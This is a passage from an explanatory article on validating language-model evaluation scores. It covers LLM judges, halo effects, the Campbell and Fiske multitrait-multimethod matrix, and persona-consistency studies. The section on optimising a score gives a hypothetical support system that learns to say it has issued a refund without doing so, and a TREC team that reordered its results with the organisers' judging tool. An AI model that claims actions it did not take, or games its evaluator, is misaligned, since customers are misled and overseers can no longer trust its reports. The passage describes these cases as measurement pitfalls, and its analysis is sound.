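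Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed define what they measure as a composite of several abilities. They recommend measuring each part separately, but accept that a combined score can be useful when no single measure is adequate.

Scores that share a scale and a purpose may still not be interchangeable. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judge models mark 977 Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1,000. The judges' marks correlated similarly with human marks (0.47 to 0.56), but the harshest and most lenient judges differed by an average of 219 points on the same essays. Correlation doesn't measure this gap, because subtracting 200 points from every mark a judge gives leaves the correlation unchanged.

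Conversion is at least partly possible here because all the judges marked the same essays for the same qualities. Sunkavalli adjusted each judge's marks using a sample of essays that people had also marked, and found that 30 to 100 essays were enough to remove most of the error that this method can remove. In the worst case, the share of essays that a judge wrongly failed fell from 56% to 10%. The adjustment corrected the judges' overall harshness or leniency but not their disagreements about which essays were better.

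Changing the unit can also change a result. Thomas and colleagues found that the results of A/B tests at Microsoft's search engine Bing differed by 20% depending on whether they averaged over interactions, sessions or people. For the shop, a few customers who contact support every day could greatly affect an average over conversations but barely affect an average over customers.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

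A column labelled "correctness" may partly measure how pleasant the replies are, especially if the same rater also scores their appeal. This possibility was left out of the example so far.

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed a way to test measures for two kinds of validity. Measures have convergent validity when different methods of measuring the same property agree, and discriminant validity when measures of different properties don't agree too closely. To test both, an evaluator measures at least two properties with at least two methods and calculates the correlation between every pair of scores, producing a table called the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

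Suppose the shop asks both people and a judge model to mark the same replies for correctness and appeal. That gives four scores per reply and six correlations between pairs of scores. The table shows two invented sets of results.

| Scores compared | What they share | Property drives the scores | Rater drives the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness by people, correctness by the model | Property | 0.70 | 0.35 |
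| Appeal by people, appeal by the model | Property | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Correctness and appeal, both by people | Rater | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Correctness and appeal, both by the model | Rater | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Correctness by people, appeal by the model | Neither | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Appeal by people, correctness by the model | Neither | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Campbell and Fiske set out four requirements:

1. Correlations between different raters' marks for the same property should be well above zero.
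2. They should be higher than correlations between scores that share neither the property nor the rater.
3. They should also be higher than correlations between one rater's marks for different properties.
4. The properties should be related to one another in the same way whichever rater marks them. This needs at least three properties to be much of a test.

The results in the third column meet the first three requirements. In the last column, the model's marks for correctness correlate at 0.90 with its own marks for appeal, but at only 0.35 with people's marks for correctness. The model appears to base both marks on one general judgment of the reply. If the shop saw only the model's marks, it might treat a single finding as two and conclude that a system was both more correct and more appealing.

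Psychologists call this a halo effect. A high correlation between one rater's marks isn't enough to prove it, because correct replies may also be more appealing. Comparing raters helps separate the two explanations. If correctness and appeal were that closely related, people's marks for correctness should also predict the model's marks for appeal, but in the last column that correlation is only 0.30.

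Campbell and Fiske give a real example from 1934, in which schoolchildren rated their classmates and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The ratings for courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, nearly as high as their reliabilities (0.82 and 0.80). But the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with the test's courtesy scores.

Part of that low figure comes from noise in the test. The correlation between two measures can't be expected to exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. The courtesy test had a reliability of 0.28 and the other measure 0.82, so the highest correlation to expect was √(0.82 × 0.28) ≈ 0.48. The actual correlation was far below that, so noise alone doesn't explain it.

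### The same test on language-model scores

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, applied the matrix to SummEval, where three experts had each rated summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Different experts' ratings of the same quality mostly correlated more strongly than a single expert's ratings of different qualities. Coherence and relevance were a partial exception. A single expert's ratings of the two correlated at 0.65 to 0.71, almost as strongly as different experts' ratings of coherence (0.69 to 0.81).

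A judge based on GPT-4 did worse. Its coherence score correlated at 0.65 with the experts' coherence ratings, but at 0.75 with each of their fluency and relevance ratings. The comparison covered only 17 summarisation systems, so chance could explain the difference, but the score still gave little information about coherence in particular.

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with four judges that are now old. The judges compared chat answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and most pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.93. Each correlation comes from a single judge, so by Campbell and Fiske's reasoning we can't tell from them whether there is a halo effect or better models are better at everything. But correctness and style seem unlikely to go together that closely on their own.

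The judges gave all their marks in one response, which may encourage them to base every mark on a single overall impression. When Sunkavalli had judges mark each aspect of an essay in a separate request, the halo effect fell by half. This result was exploratory, but using separate requests is an easy change to make.

Newer judges that mark one criterion at a time do seem to distinguish between criteria, but their marks can still be wrong. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied the open models Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 on SummEval. Each of the four qualities was associated with different internal features of the models. But the judges' fluency marks agreed with the experts' less than expected by chance (Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, was −0.42 and −0.11).

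The prompt may partly explain this. It included an instruction to penalise formatting problems, and every summary in SummEval is in lower case. A judge that took marks off every summary for this would agree poorly with the experts even if it ranked the summaries in the right order. Its fluency marks could then be distinct from its other marks and still fail to measure what the experts meant by fluency.

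The most recent study to apply Campbell and Fiske's test is Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*. They had language models play particular people and measured six personality traits, such as assertiveness and intellectual curiosity, in three ways:

- The model answered a questionnaire about itself in character.
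- It chose what to do in set situations, where each option had a fixed score.
- It wrote free responses, which a judge model marked.

The researchers then checked whether scores for the same trait agreed more across methods than scores for different traits did. Same-trait scores agreed more in 68% of tests on well-known characters and public figures, and in 75% and 63% of tests on personas drawn from two collections of chat logs. If each test compared a single pair of correlations, scores that didn't distinguish the traits at all would pass about half the time. The scores therefore seem to distinguish the traits somewhat, but anyone who reads a difference in one trait as specific to that trait will often be wrong.

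The study's three methods are also less independent than they look, because the same model produced the answers for each. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't show how much of the agreement comes from the persona and how much from the model's own style.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared models' reports of their own behaviour with ratings of that behaviour by people and by judge models. For responsiveness (how well a model adapts to the user and engages with the request), self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. Someone who used only the two model-based measures would have thought they confirmed each other. The study covered 25 models and did not correct for multiple tests, so the difference is only suggestive.

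Contreras also found that the judges' verbosity ratings were close to a simple word count. Their correlation with the number of words was 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. People seem to have meant something more than length by "verbose".

Measures can agree because they share a flaw. Thomas and colleagues describe how a measure of search quality might agree with users' clicks only because both depend on key terms in a page's title. In the shop's matrix, people's and the model's ratings of correctness might agree because both are higher for longer replies. The evaluator would then need a check that doesn't depend on raters' impressions, such as comparing the replies with the written policy.

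### What happens when developers optimise a score

A score can track a property well across existing systems but stop tracking it once developers use the score to train or select new ones.

A company that tests many variants on Arena and keeps the best will tend to overestimate its improvement through selection alone. Suppose each variant's score is its true quality plus an independent error. If quality and error are both normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of any variant's lead over the mean is error. A variant that scores 10 points above average is probably only about 5 points better than average. Choosing the highest scorer is still sensible, but the company should expect a smaller improvement than it measured.

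Training can do more damage because it changes how systems behave. Suppose that support systems now on the market nearly always have issued a refund when they say "I've issued your refund". A judge that reads only conversations will then be fairly accurate, and checking it against the database will confirm this. But if a developer rewards a system whenever the judge accepts a conversation, the system can earn the reward by issuing the refund or by just saying that it has, and saying so is easier to learn. The sentence the judge relies on then no longer indicates a refund, even though the judge itself hasn't changed.

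In the medical rubric experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, strong models mostly preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric and the original model's answers when they didn't.

A developer can also build the scoring method into the system. Thomas and colleagues describe a team at TREC in 2024 that knew which model-based tool the organisers were using to judge search results. The team used the same tool to reorder its own results, and its system scored well. Because the same tool was used to order and judge the results, the high score was little evidence that searchers would find them better.

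A score can remain useful even when a model is trained to raise it. Experts preferred the research plans of the model that Goel and colleagues trained on rubric scores. To check whether its own score is still useful, the shop should keep at least one measure out of training, preferably one that works differently. For example, if it trains on the judge's verdicts, it can check the database. If the training score rises while the other measure stays flat or falls, the shop should stop relying on the training score.

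The developer should also repeat any validation of the scoring method on the new system's outputs. A judge that agreed closely with people on last year's outputs may not do so on outputs from a system trained to satisfy that judge.

### Choosing a method

An evaluator should write down the claim, including what would count as a bad output, before choosing a method. Thomas and colleagues have found that people often struggle to define quality in the abstract, and that it helps to start with bad examples. For the shop, these might include a wrong return deadline, a refund to the wrong card and a reply that blames the customer. Exact match can detect the wrong deadline and a pass rate can detect the misdirected refund, but judging whether a reply blames the customer takes a rubric or a person.

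Damaging good outputs on purpose, as in the rubric test on clinical cases, also tests the scoring method. Varying the amount of damage shows how large a fault must be before the method detects it.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds that a judge has to pass two kinds of test. Its verdict should stay the same after an edit that doesn't affect the property being judged, and change after a small edit that does. For example, a verdict on correctness should stay the same when the greeting is made friendlier, but change when "30 days" becomes "60 days". Agreement with people can't replace these tests. Chen and colleagues found that a program using only the surface form of the answers could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench.

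The evaluator should run such checks separately for each kind of task. In the experiment by Morabito and colleagues, the correlation between GPT-5's marks and people's was low on average but varied widely between tasks. It was 0.58 for recreating an image, but only 0.17 for the job-application message and 0.16 for the acronyms.

The table lists the questions that evaluators most often ask, with a check for each method's main weakness.

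| Question | Suitable method | Main blind spot | Check to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the system give a known short answer? | Exact match | Correct answers in an unexpected form | Read a sample of each system's rejected outputs |
| Did it give the right answer in its own words? | Answer matching | Errors in the reference answers | Have an expert verify a sample of the references |
| Does the output work? | Pass rate | Faults that the tests don't cover | Have experts review some outputs that passed and some that failed |
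| Will it work every time? | Pass^k, the chance that all k attempts pass | Situations missing from the test tasks | Compare the test tasks with a sample of real requests |
| Which output do people prefer? | Pairwise preference | Errors that voters can't see, and whether either output is good enough | Repeat some votes with the order swapped and lengths matched, and fact-check some winners |
| Does the output meet particular requirements? | Rubric review | Anything the rubric leaves out | Delete the most important part of a good output and see how far the score falls |
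| What would human raters say about outputs too numerous for them to read? | Judge model, corrected using human labels | Errors that several judges share | Have people label a random sample, including cases where all the judges agree |
| Are two scores measuring different properties? | Multitrait-multimethod matrix | Biases common to all the raters | Add a measure that doesn't rely on raters, such as a database check |
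| Did training improve the system? | A method that played no part in training | Flaws that it shares with the training score | Have people compare outputs from before and after training without knowing which is which |
| Did the output help the person in the end? | Follow-up with users | People who don't reply | Compare those who replied with those who didn't, using records that cover both |
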